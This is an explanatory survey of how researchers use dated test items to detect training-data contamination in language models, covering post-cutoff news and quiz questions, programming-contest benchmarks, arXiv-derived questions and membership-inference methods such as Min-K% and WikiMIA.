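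In the standard setting, GPT-4 declined to answer 191 of the 263 questions from 2023 and got 53 of the other 72 right. Because the declined questions counted as wrong, its accuracy was 20.15%, less than half of GPT-3.5's and below the 25% expected from guessing among four choices.

Declining to answer was often the model's best option, because no amount of skill would let it work out which country an earthquake struck after its training ended. The test can still measure whether the model can identify questions it lacks the facts to answer. That is useful, but it is different from measuring whether a skill carries over to new material.

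A model can work out the answers to some news questions without having seen the news. One question from 2020 asks what NASA wanted to buy to encourage private space exploration, and a reader who had missed the news could make a good guess from choices that include Moon rocks, Mars surface samples and asteroid chunks. Other questions can't be answered from general knowledge, such as one from the same year that asks whether a 7.4-magnitude earthquake struck the south of Colombia, El Salvador, Guatemala or Mexico. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that the two models could readily infer the answers to some of the 2023 questions too, which helps explain why both were right far more often than chance when they answered.

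Accuracy on answered questions is also hard to compare when models decline to answer different questions. GPT-3.5 answered 169 of the 2023 questions with 69.23% accuracy, and GPT-4 answered 72 with 73.61% accuracy. A cautious model will tend to answer the easier questions, so GPT-4's lead may partly reflect which questions it answered.

### What a wrong answer costs

Which model handled the 2023 questions better depends on how bad it is to be wrong. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. A model with probability p of being right expects to gain p − c(1 − p) by answering, so it should answer only if

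p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 50% if a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 75% if it does three times as much harm.

In the standard setting, GPT-3.5 gave 117 right and 52 wrong answers to the 2023 questions, and GPT-4 gave 53 right and 19 wrong. If a right answer earns one point, GPT-3.5 scores higher unless each wrong answer loses more than about 1.9 points. Wang, Chen and colleagues judge GPT-4 more reliable because it refused more of the questions it should not have been able to answer, but a user who is happy with a decent guess might prefer GPT-3.5.

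The difference in refusal rates between old and new questions is more informative than the rate on new questions alone, because a model may refuse both equally often. In the standard setting, GPT-4's refusal rate was 58 percentage points higher on 2023 questions than on 2020 questions, while GPT-3.5's was 20 points higher. Offering "I don't know" as an option increased the difference to 37 points for GPT-3.5 but reduced it to 52 for GPT-4, because GPT-4 also began to refuse 2020 questions and answered 142 fewer of them correctly. GPT-4's accuracy on the 2023 questions it answered rose to 86.21%, but this figure is based on only 29 answers and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 95%.

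The researchers concluded that the extra choice did not help GPT-3.5 identify uncertain events, because its accuracy on the questions it answered fell. The figures could also mean that GPT-3.5 got better at telling new questions from old ones, but that the questions it declined were not especially the ones it would have got wrong.

Refusal also depends heavily on the prompt, even though the prompt doesn't change what a model learned in training. In another experiment, Wang, Chen and colleagues put five solved news questions from January 2021 before each 2020 question. GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from 15.91% to 1.29%. It answered about 125 more questions but got about 12 fewer right, which suggests that it had mostly been refusing questions it couldn't answer. GPT-4 answered about 78 more and got about 60 more right, so it had been refusing many questions it could answer. Using five machine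 learning questions instead raised GPT-4's refusal rate from 14.74% to 19.38%.

### The 2023 questions become the old ones

In a similar test, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, used RealtimeQA's 2023 questions as in-distribution data and compared them with questions from 6 August to 31 December 2025, after the cutoffs of all the models they tested. The models were open and had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so the results do not carry over directly to the largest commercial systems.

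The study was about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can make one from an ordinary instruction-tuned model by fine-tuning it on written-out reasoning (reasoning traces), by rewarding it for good results through reinforcement learning, or by distillation, in which it learns from the output of a stronger reasoning model. Kini and colleagues compared models of each type with instruction-tuned ones. They dropped the multiple-choice format and asked for the exact answer, which makes lucky guesses rarer.

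The models fine-tuned on reasoning traces refused 77.39% of the 2025 questions, a higher rate than GPT-4's 72.62% in *DecodingTrust*. They also refused 73.55% of the 2023 questions, and they got almost none right in either period. The difference of about 4 points between the two years suggests that the date of the event had very little to do with their refusals, so the high 2025 rate alone is not good evidence of caution.

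The researchers thought the other groups of models refused too rarely. The ordinary instruction-tuned models declined 24.52% of the 2025 questions, the models trained with reinforcement learning 16.66%, and the distilled models 8.15%. Nearly all their answers were wrong, so declining more often would have improved their scores under almost any penalty for mistakes.

Accuracy on the old questions was already so low that it had little room to fall after the cutoff, so this test provides little evidence about such a loss. The instruction-tuned models scored 6.31% on 2023 questions and 5.22% on 2025 questions, and the models trained with reinforcement learning went from 6.39% to 3.77%. The exact-match rule may partly explain the low scores, because it rejects a right answer in slightly different words, but small models may also know little about 2023's news. If so, refusing most of those questions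 was more reasonable than Kini and colleagues imply when they describe it as a policy of refusing by default.

There are signs that the fine-tuning changed how these models respond in general. The smallest of them refused every short question about ethics when it got no examples, and none when it got five. Kini and colleagues also measured how far each kind of training had moved a model's outputs away from those of its instruction-tuned counterpart. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(y | x) is the probability that the reasoning model gives response y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the probability under the original model, the divergence is

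D = average of log( P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ) over responses y from the reasoning model

The measure is zero if the two models respond identically. On the news prompts, for models with 1.5 billion parameters, it was 294 after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, 8 after reinforcement learning and 12 after distillation. It adds up over a whole response, so long outputs can inflate it, and the researchers do not claim that it explains the refusals. Still, a change that large fits a model that has picked up a new way of answering everything, in which case the fault would lie in its post-training rather than in the novelty of the 2025 news.

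### New questions about old facts

A question can be new even if it asks for an old fact. The American quiz show *Jeopardy!* produces thousands of such questions. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B on a public dataset of 529,939 clues from 41 seasons of the show. The model's weights are downloadable and fit into 9 gigabytes when compressed. It had to answer every clue, and software compared its responses with the official ones, allowing small differences in wording.

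IBM's Watson, which beat two Jeopardy! champions in 2011, answered only when its confidence passed a threshold. Noever and McKee cite an earlier analysis in which Watson was right on 75.4% of all clues and 94.1% of those it attempted. Their own test forces a response, so refusals, the main complication in the news tests, don't affect their accuracy figures.

Qwen2.5-14B got 67.0% of all clues right and 65.0% of the 8,950 that aired in 2025, after its cutoff. The 2025 clues make up less than 2% of the total, so including them hardly changes the overall figure. With this many clues, the two-point gap is larger than chance would explain, but it may have nothing to do with the cutoff. The model's accuracy on individual years since the late 1990s ranges from about 65% to 70%, so 2025 is at the low end of the ordinary range. In a smaller sample, the accuracy of five open models stayed flat or fell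 slightly from the 1990s to the 2020s, which could also produce a small gap without any memorisation.

Noever and McKee call the result "out-of-distribution reach", but it is good evidence for a narrower claim, that the model does not depend on having memorised the clues. A hypothetical clue from March 2025 might ask which metal is mixed with copper to make bronze. Its wording might be new, but thousands of older texts would contain the answer, and earlier seasons would include many clues in the same style. The individual clues are new, but most of the knowledge they require predates the cutoff. A few 2025 clues presumably concern recent events, but the researchers do not score those separately.

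The type of clue affected accuracy far more than the year did. In the same dataset, Qwen2.5-14B answered 88% of science clues correctly but only 58% of clues that depend on wordplay. Wordplay clues are therefore more useful than newer clues for finding the limits of such a model.

Noever and McKee also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger commercial model from Anthropic, on 300 clues from the full dataset and 300 from the 2025 clues. It scored 96.0% and 95.0%, a difference of three clues, well within chance. They write that the 2025 clues did not exist when the model was trained, but they give no cutoff date for it, and they based the split on the cutoff of Qwen2.5, a much earlier model.

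The dates make their claim doubtful. A full game has 61 clues, so 8,950 clues are about 147 games. At five games a week, those would run from January to late July 2025. The leaderboard of Pęzik and colleagues lists a stated cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model in the same series as Opus 4.8. Unless Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 older training data than its predecessor, all or nearly all of the "post-cutoff" clues aired before Opus 4.8's cutoff. Its 95.0% would then be a score on clues it may have seen. The split is sound for Qwen2.5-14B, because Alibaba released the weights in 2024, before any of the 2025 clues aired.

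## Programming problems and scientific papers sorted by date

Programming contests allow a better comparison across a model's cutoff than reviews or quiz clues. Contest sites have published problems with exact dates for many years and rate how hard each one is for people, and a computer can check a solution by running it. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) used two such sites to study post-cutoff decay, meaning lower accuracy on items dated after a model's cutoff than on those dated before it. On Codeforces, people compete to write programs that pass a set of test cases. Project Euler publishes mathematical puzzles, usually with a single number as the answer. The researchers tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a stated cutoff of September 2021, on both kinds of problem.

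### Copies of a problem on GitHub

Since newer problems may be harder, Roberts and colleagues also measured how often each problem appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. They collected the public repositories that mention Codeforces or Project Euler and counted the matches for each problem's title or ID. A problem with many matches probably also appeared often in the training data if it came out before the cutoff.

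They combined this count with the sites' difficulty ratings in a regression. If p is the probability that the model's program passes a test case, the regression for Codeforces has the form

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b · difficulty + g · log(GitHub count)

with separate values of b and g before and after the cutoff. Because the equation includes difficulty, g describes how success varies with the GitHub count among problems with the same rating. The researchers report it as an odds ratio, e to the power of g. This is the factor by which the odds p / (1 − p) change when the logarithm of the count rises by one, so a value of 1 means no relationship. The Codeforces data covers 6,738 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it:

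| Model | GitHub odds ratio before the cutoff (95% interval) | GitHub odds ratio after the cutoff (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

GPT-4 did better on problems with more copies on GitHub, but only if they were published before its training cutoff. This is stronger evidence of memorisation than a drop in accuracy alone. If the newer problems were just harder, GPT-4 would do worse on all of them, but the link with GitHub copies should remain. Popular problems might also have clearer wording, which would make them easier at the same rating, but that advantage should persist after the cutoff. Memorisation explains the whole pattern, because copies can only help a model that saw them in training.

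The GitHub link could also vanish if GPT-4 failed almost everything after the cutoff, since there would be no successes left to explain. This happened on Project Euler, where neither model solved any of the newer problems, so GPT-4's odds ratio of 1.478 on the older problems can't be compared with a later one. On Codeforces, however, the link between difficulty and success remained strong after the cutoff, weakening by only about a third on the logarithmic scale. If the GitHub link had weakened by the same proportion, GPT-4's odds ratio would be about 1.03, which is above the interval in the table.

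The case is weaker for GPT-3.5 Turbo because its interval after the cutoff includes its value from before the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues suggest that it may have been trained on more of the newer problems than GPT-4 was. That would fit the second changepoint, in April 2022, that Pęzik and colleagues found in a later version of the model.

The number of GitHub matches also has a small effect on Codeforces results. If GPT-4 has a 50% chance of passing a test case for one problem, its chance would be about 55% for a problem with a hundred times as many matches, assuming that the researchers used natural logarithms. The count is only a rough guide to what was in the training data, which may make the effect look smaller than it is. A plain binomial regression also tends to make the intervals too narrow, because it treats test cases as independent, though a program that fails one case often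 fails others from the same problem.

Two further tests fit the memorisation account less well. Roberts and colleagues gave the models a problem's ID and asked for its title. The problem's GitHub count made no difference to the models' success, either before or after the cutoff. When asked for Codeforces's topic tags, the models did worse on problems with more GitHub matches. The researchers suspect that people rarely copy the tags along with the problem.

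The test cases had also changed over the years. The median length of the hidden inputs rose from 21 characters before the cutoff to 27 after it, and the median length of the public examples rose from 18 to 38. A change like this could alter pass rates without any change in what the models had memorised.

### Three drops at three dates

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench*, a permanent benchmark for comparisons of this kind. They collect problems from the contest sites Codeforces, LeetCode and AtCoder and label each with its contest date. An evaluator can then test a model only on problems from after its training cutoff, or from after its release if the developer has not stated a cutoff. The version in the paper has 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. Each model writes ten programs per problem, and its score is the share of programs that pass every test case.

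Scores on LeetCode problems dropped starting with those from September 2023 for DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model, November 2023 for GPT-4o and February 2024 for Mistral's coding model Codestral. DeepSeek released its model in September 2023, and GPT-4o's stated cutoff was November 2023, according to Jain and colleagues. The base version of the DeepSeek model fell from about 60% on the May problems to about zero on the September ones. Codestral's drop was much smaller, from 36.5% to 28.3%.

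Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable for all models. On LeetCode, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models had no comparable drop. There was no reason to expect one from GPT-4 Turbo, because its April 2023 cutoff came before the first problem in the set. The Claude 3 models had an August 2023 cutoff, so their steady scores suggest that any earlier LeetCode problems in their training data helped them little.

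### Two models with different cutoffs

The different dates help rule out difficulty as the explanation. If LeetCode had started setting harder problems in September 2023, GPT-4o's score should have fallen then too, but it did not fall until November.

An invented example shows how to put a number on this. Model A's training data ends in December 2023 and model B's in December 2024, and both attempt the same problems:

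| Model (all numbers invented) | 2023 problems | 2024 problems | 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (data ends December 2023) | 60% | 46% | 41% |
| B (data ends December 2024) | 72% | 68% | 52% |

Between 2023 and 2024, A's accuracy falls by 14 points. B's training data covers both years, so its fall of 4 points suggests that the 2024 problems were slightly harder. The rest of A's fall is an estimate of how much A gained from exposure to the older problems:

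(60 − 46) − (72 − 68) = 10 points

Comparing 2024 with 2025 gives a second estimate. A's training data covers neither year, so its further fall of 5 points reflects harder problems. B falls by 16 points, which leaves 11 points attributable to exposure.

The calculation assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if one model is much stronger. It also assumes that B's data covers 2024 as thoroughly as 2023. Recent problems have had less time to spread across the web, so reduced exposure may already have lowered B's score, and the estimate of 10 points would then be too low. The method also needs a lot of data, because with 300 problems a year, the margin of error on each estimate could be as large as 11 points.

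Even a precise estimate of exposure would measure more than memorisation. A model trained on 2024 text may have learned a technique that became popular that year, and would then do better on 2024 problems without having seen any of them.

### Why test items expire

A dated item becomes less useful as newer models are trained on later data. A problem from April 2025 is new to a model whose training data ends in January 2025, but a model with data up to August 2025 may have been trained on it and several published solutions. A fair comparison of two models can only use items dated after the later cutoff. When Jain and colleagues excluded problems from before September 2023 because of the DeepSeek models, 349 of their 511 problems were left.

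Rolling benchmarks deal with this by adding new items regularly. LiveCodeBench keeps its old problems, so the evaluator has to choose the right dates. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) replaces old questions instead. Its 1,000 questions are divided into 18 tasks covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. Some tasks use recent material, such as news articles from *The Guardian*, film synopses or the abstracts of new scientific papers. In one of them, a program inserts typos into an abstract and the model has to correct them without changing anything else.

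White and colleagues plan to replace a sixth of the questions each month on average, which would renew the whole benchmark about every six months. They publish new questions only after a month, so about a sixth of the set is always private. The first two updates replaced fewer questions than planned. The first added 90 questions and replaced none, and the second replaced 132.

Not every LiveBench question is post-cutoff data, even though the benchmark uses recent source material. A program generates the logic puzzles and people wrote the spatial questions, so the novelty of these questions does not depend on a date. The mathematics questions include reworded problems from AIME 2024, a US school competition held early that year, so a model trained on text from mid-2024 could have seen the originals.

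LiveBench is also poorly suited to measuring how much a model's scores fall on material from after its training cutoff. White and colleagues choose which tasks to update by how old the tasks are and how well current models do on them. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but a lower score after an update may only mean that easy questions were removed.

Both benchmarks were still in use in 2026. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, uses the sixth release of LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. The newest problem was 17 months old when the paper appeared. Claude Opus 4.5 has a stated cutoff of August 2025, so it may have been trained on every problem in that release. Following the usual advice to test on the most recent problems would still provide no post-cutoff data for such a model.

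*Position* (2026), a May paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance, uses LiveBench leaderboard results for 58 models on 21 datasets. By then, LiveBench had grown from six categories to seven. The paper restates the plan to replace a sixth of the benchmark's questions each month, but the numbers of models and datasets don't show how many questions were recent.

### New dates on old problems

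A problem may be older than the contest it appears in, so the contest date does not guarantee that the problem was absent from a model's training data. The problem's author may have reused a known exercise with new numbers, knowingly or not, and the solution may have been online for a decade. For example, a 2025 contest might include a problem about finding the fewest coins that make up a given sum. The story and numbers might be new, but the method has been in textbooks for decades.

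A later paper prints three problems as examples from LiveCodeBench, and they illustrate the risk. One is to find two numbers in an array that add up to a target, an exercise programmers were solving long before May 2023. Either some recycled problems got into the benchmark, or the paper simplified its examples for the reader.

When problems dated after a model's training cutoff are recycled from older ones, the model can answer some of them from memory, so its score drops less after the cutoff. A steady score is therefore weak evidence that the model does well on unfamiliar problems.

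### 1,643 questions from scientific papers

Those examples come from *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026), which studies how the form of a question affects decay. The researchers started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write questions based on theorems in the papers, each with one definite answer and requiring more than five steps of reasoning. A second model removed trivial questions and duplicates, and people rejected 47 of the remaining 1,690, leaving 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers, spread roughly evenly over the 26 months.

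Eight models answered them without web access, and o4-mini, which was also one of the eight, marked the answers. The table gives each model's change in accuracy, in percentage points, from questions based on papers before its cutoff to questions based on later ones:

| Model | Cutoff | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | −3.5 | +4.9 |
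| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | −5.2 | +0.4 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +1.6 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +4.1 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +3.1 | +5.9 |

Accuracy rose after the cutoff in 14 of the 16 cases. The mean change was +2.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.61 to +3.78.

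Lacking the source papers should not improve a model's score, so something else must have changed. Zhang, Dev and colleagues call the rise a puzzle and suggest that a larger share of papers may be trivial as more appear each year, which would lead to easier questions. The figures fit this idea. Every model improved in physics, which accounts for about four fifths of the total gain. The three models with cutoffs in 2023 gained almost nothing on average, while the other five gained about 3.5 points. This would happen if the questions became easier mainly towards the end of the period, because those months make up most or all of the later group for a model with a late cutoff.

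The confidence interval is also too narrow, because the researchers treat the 16 results as independent even though all eight models answered the same questions. An easy batch of physics questions from spring 2025 would raise all eight models' scores together.

Testing a model trained on text from after June 2025 could largely settle whether the later questions are easier. All the questions would predate its training cutoff, so if it also did better on the later ones, they are probably easier.

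### Blanks in the abstracts

To see whether the form of the question matters, Zhang, Dev and colleagues made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers. They removed five important terms from each of 400 abstracts and asked three of the models to restore them. Judged by o4-mini, all three did slightly worse on the later papers. Scores fell from 49.7% to 49.0% for o4-mini, from 40.0% to 37.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 34.2% to 32.7% for Llama 4 Scout.

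These drops are too small to prove much. The test has about 2,000 blanks, and even if they were split evenly between old and new papers, each difference would have a margin of error of at least 4 points. Llama 4 Scout even gained half a point on a measure based on word overlap with the original text. A second set of abstracts, from an earlier benchmark called RealMath, provides better evidence. On that set, scores fell by 3.8 points for GPT-4o mini, 3.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.3 points for Llama 3.1 405B.

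The models did nearly as well on abstracts that appeared after their cutoffs, so most of the right answers in either set cannot have come from memory of the abstract. Some blanks are easy to fill from context. In one printed example, the missing word comes before "insertion algorithm", and the next sentence mentions "the Berele insertion process".

The remaining decay could come from memorised abstracts, as the researchers propose, or from changes in the language of research. A later abstract is more likely to include a term that became common after the cutoff, or the name of someone who had recently proved a theorem. A model might miss these words because they are unfamiliar, even if it had never memorised an older abstract.

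### Rewritten contest and news questions

Zhang, Dev and colleagues believe the model-written questions show no decay because they no longer resemble the source. Even if a model saw a paper in training, a question worded differently might not trigger recall of it. To test this on material known to show decay, they had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the names, settings and test values but keeping the solution method. GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer did clearly worse on problems from after the cutoff.

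The LiveCodeBench result is better evidence for this explanation than the arXiv questions, because the reworded problems, old and new, are still solved by their original methods. If the later problems had required harder methods, the drop should have remained after the rewording. However, o4-mini also rewrote the expected outputs, and any mistakes in them would cause correct programs to be marked wrong. This would lower scores on both old and new problems and shrink the gap between them.

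The researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia and had o4-mini reword them without changing the answers. The change in accuracy after the cutoff, in percentage points, was:

| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | 2.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | 2.03 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | 3.85 |

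The rewording reduced the decay but did not always remove it, and GPT-4o mini still lost about 5 points. Some loss is expected even without contamination, because the later questions concern events the models could not know about. Contest problems test the contamination explanation better, since their solutions don't depend on recent facts.

### Tracing answers to training documents

The next experiment used OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Zhang, Dev and colleagues picked 40 scientific papers from its training corpus and made one fill-in-the-blank question and one model-written question from each. They then estimated which training documents most influenced the 7-billion-parameter version's answers.

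The method, called influence functions, estimates what would happen if a document had counted slightly more in training. For a training document z, the influence on an answer is approximately

influence(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f is the log probability the model gives to the answer, and L is the model's training loss on the document. Each gradient ∇ describes how f or L changes with the parameters. The matrix G approximates the curvature of the loss, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. A document has a large positive influence if giving it more weight would move the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

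The researchers ranked a sample of 10,000 documents that included the 40 papers. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions (77.5%) and in the top three for all 40. For the model-written questions, it ranked first for 17.5% and in the top three for 25%.

This supports the idea that new wording weakens the connection between a question and its source. But a fill-in-the-blank question is mostly a copy of the abstract, so the paper's high rank is unsurprising and does not show that the model could recall the missing words. A sample of 10,000 documents also leaves out most of the corpus, including other papers that may state the same theorem.

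This experiment does not support the paper's claim that questions from known training papers show no decay, because all 40 papers were in the training data and there was no later group for comparison. A direct test would measure OLMo 2's accuracy on both kinds of question, using papers in its corpus and similar papers outside it.

The main warning from Zhang, Dev and colleagues in *Test of Time*, which does not depend on that experiment, is that a lack of decay does not prove a lack of contamination. Their figures show how easily a change in difficulty or wording could hide the effect of contamination. A drop after the cutoff also needs support from a second comparison, such as the GitHub counts or a model with a different cutoff.

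### One problem in four programming languages

Another useful comparison is between programming languages. Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Perish or Flourish?*, tested GPT-4o on 721 LeetCode problems from 2021 to 2025, asking for each solution in Java, which is very widely used, and in Scala, OCaml and Haskell, which are much less common. In Java, its success rate was 52.0% on problems published before the cutoff and 32.8% on later ones. In Scala, the rates were 35.8% and 21.6%. Lang and colleagues describe its accuracy in OCaml and Haskell as low and stable throughout.

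Because the problems are the same in every language, a rise in their difficulty should have affected all four. Contamination explains the difference better. LeetCode provides no starting code for OCaml or Haskell, so the web probably has far fewer solutions to its problems in those languages. If GPT-4o had memorised the idea behind each solution, it might have used it in OCaml too. The flat results there suggest that the drop after the cutoff was mostly due to the lack of memorised code for newer problems.

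GPT-4o's overall success rate in Scala was 38.8%, higher than both the "before" and the "after" value, so those values can't be averages over all the older and all the newer problems. They presumably come from two of the six periods into which the researchers divided the data. The description of OCaml as "low" is odd, since its overall rate of 36.2% was close to Scala's. About 21% of GPT-4o's programs in both OCaml and Haskell failed to compile, compared with 6% in Java. Such failures may depend little on a problem's age and could hide part of a drop in success on newer problems.

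### A smooth curve over the years

In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no sudden drop in success rate on newer problems, which might have indicated memorisation of the older ones. The benchmark has 322 contest problems in which a program must obtain information by sending questions to a judge program. For each year, they averaged each model's success rate over all problems from that year or later, and these averages changed only gradually from one year to the next.

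However, this method can hide a sudden change, because each average includes all later years. For example, a hypothetical model might solve 60% of the problems from each year from 2019 to 2023 but only 30% of those from 2024 and 2025. With the same number of problems per year, its averages for the starting years 2019 to 2024 would be 51%, 50%, 48%, 45%, 40% and 30%. The 30-point drop between 2023 and 2024 would look like a gradual decline, with no step larger than 10 points. Separate scores for each year would show the full drop.

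The dates also limit the test because Claude Opus 4.5 may have been trained on nearly all of the problems, leaving hardly any from after its cutoff on which its score could drop. Li and colleagues conclude only that no single date seems to drive the scores. They plan to update the benchmark twice a year, so later tests of the same models would include more problems from after the models' cutoffs.

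## WikiMIA and the difference between old and new text

A drop in accuracy on problems published after a model's cutoff is indirect evidence that the older problems were in its training data. Membership inference is a more direct approach that uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given text was in its training data. If it worked reliably, evaluators could check each item in a test set for contamination without access to the corpus. But to test a method, researchers need texts that they already know were or weren't in the training data. For models with secret training data, they have mostly relied on dates, so many of their experiments have really measured how old text differs from new text.

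### 788 Wikipedia pages

The best-known benchmark of this kind is WikiMIA, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. MIA stands for "membership inference attack", a term from privacy research. They collected 394 Wikipedia pages about events, all created after 1 January 2023, and labelled them as unseen. They then randomly selected 394 event pages created before 2017 as the seen group. Many developers train on Wikipedia, so a model built between those dates has probably seen the older pages and cannot have seen the newer ones.

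Shi and colleagues removed lists and timelines, cut the pages to several fixed lengths, and had ChatGPT paraphrase them for a second version of the test, but they did not control for the age of the pages. Every page in the seen group is at least six years older than every page in the unseen group, so any method that can sort the pages by age will appear to detect training data.

### The least probable words

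Shi and colleagues also proposed a detection method called Min-K%. They reasoned that an unseen text probably contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, while a text from the training data is less likely to. The method takes the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over those tokens only

E is the number of tokens in the sum. A score above some threshold counts as evidence that the text was in the training data. Shi and colleagues used K = 20, so in a passage of ten tokens only the two least probable ones matter:

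| Ten-token passage (all numbers invented) | Two lowest probabilities | Score | Verdict with a threshold of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.05 and 0.02 | −3.45 | Seen (right) |
| Unseen, names a new politician | 0.004 and 0.001 | −6.21 | Unseen (right) |
| Unseen, everyday words only | 0.10 and 0.06 | −2.56 | Seen (wrong) |

The third passage gets the highest score because nothing in it is surprising. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this weakness in the method, which tends to classify unseen text made of common words as training data. The second verdict is right, but the new name would have lowered the score whether or not the model had memorised any older pages.

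The usual measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Across five models and both versions of WikiMIA, Min-K% averaged 0.72, compared with 0.67 for plain perplexity.

Paraphrasing the pages barely affected Min-K%. On GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.74. This could mean the model had memorized the content of the pages as well as their wording. It could also mean that Min-K% responds to the age of the content, since a paraphrase of a page about a 2023 election is still about a 2023 election.

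Shi and colleagues used Min-K% to test whether GPT-3 had trained on copyrighted books. They set a threshold with excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023. They then applied it to 100 other copyrighted books and concluded that for nearly 90 of them, GPT-3 had trained on more than half the excerpts. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used Min-K% to support a claim that a new test set was mostly absent from models' training data. The paper states the decision rule backwards, saying that high scores indicate unseen text. Following the rule as printed would reverse every result, though the mistake may be only in the write-up.

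### Guessing without the model

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested how well the two groups can be separated without using a language model. Their simplest method extracts the dates mentioned in a passage and guesses "seen" if the latest is before 2023. A second method is a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and learns from labelled examples which words are typical of each group. They trained it on 80% of the passages and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different splits. A third method picks out rare words or short phrases that occur almost only in the seen group.

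For several datasets, they report a method's true positive rate (the share of seen texts it correctly flags) at a fixed false positive rate (the share of unseen texts it wrongly flags). Random guessing gives equal rates. On WikiMIA, at a false positive rate of 5%, a method using only dates identified 52.3% of the seen pages, and one using a bag of words identified 94.7%. The best published attack, which unlike these two methods used a language model, identified 43.2%.

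Das and colleagues found the same problem in seven other datasets:

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (the GPT-3 book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
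| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the clues have nothing to do with what the texts are about. The Gutenberg dataset contains only books published between 1850 and 1910, so that the two groups would match. But Project Gutenberg had changed the preface it adds to each book, and links that once ended in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Even without the prefaces, the text of the books gave 16.6%. For the arXiv papers from all earlier months, the years of the works they cite were enough. Papers from February and March 2023 were much harder to separate, although the name of GPT-4, which was released in mid-March, was one of two terms about 25 times more common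 in the March papers.

The title of the study overstates some of these results, since three of the eight margins are under one percentage point. Even so, if a blind classifier, which doesn't use the model, does much better than chance, an attack with a similar score may have detected only the difference between the two groups of text. This undermines the GPT-3 finding about copyrighted books. The threshold for that finding came from comparing older books with books from 2023, and a bag-of-words classifier separated those better than Min-K% did. The classifier still reached an AUC of 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test data.

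### Seen and unseen text from the same period

To find out how much of the attacks' success depends on age, researchers can compare seen and unseen texts from the same period. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* with the Pythia models, which learned from The Pile. The Pile's creators had set aside a test portion, so the researchers could take seen texts from the training portion and unseen ones from the test portion. They then replaced the unseen Wikipedia passages with passages from articles created in August 2023 or later. The AUCs for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, were:

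| Attack | What it scores | Unseen text from the same period | Unseen text from August 2023 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average log probability | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% | The least probable tokens only | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Compression | Loss relative to the size of the compressed text | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | Loss compared with slightly altered copies | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| Reference | Loss compared with that of a second model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

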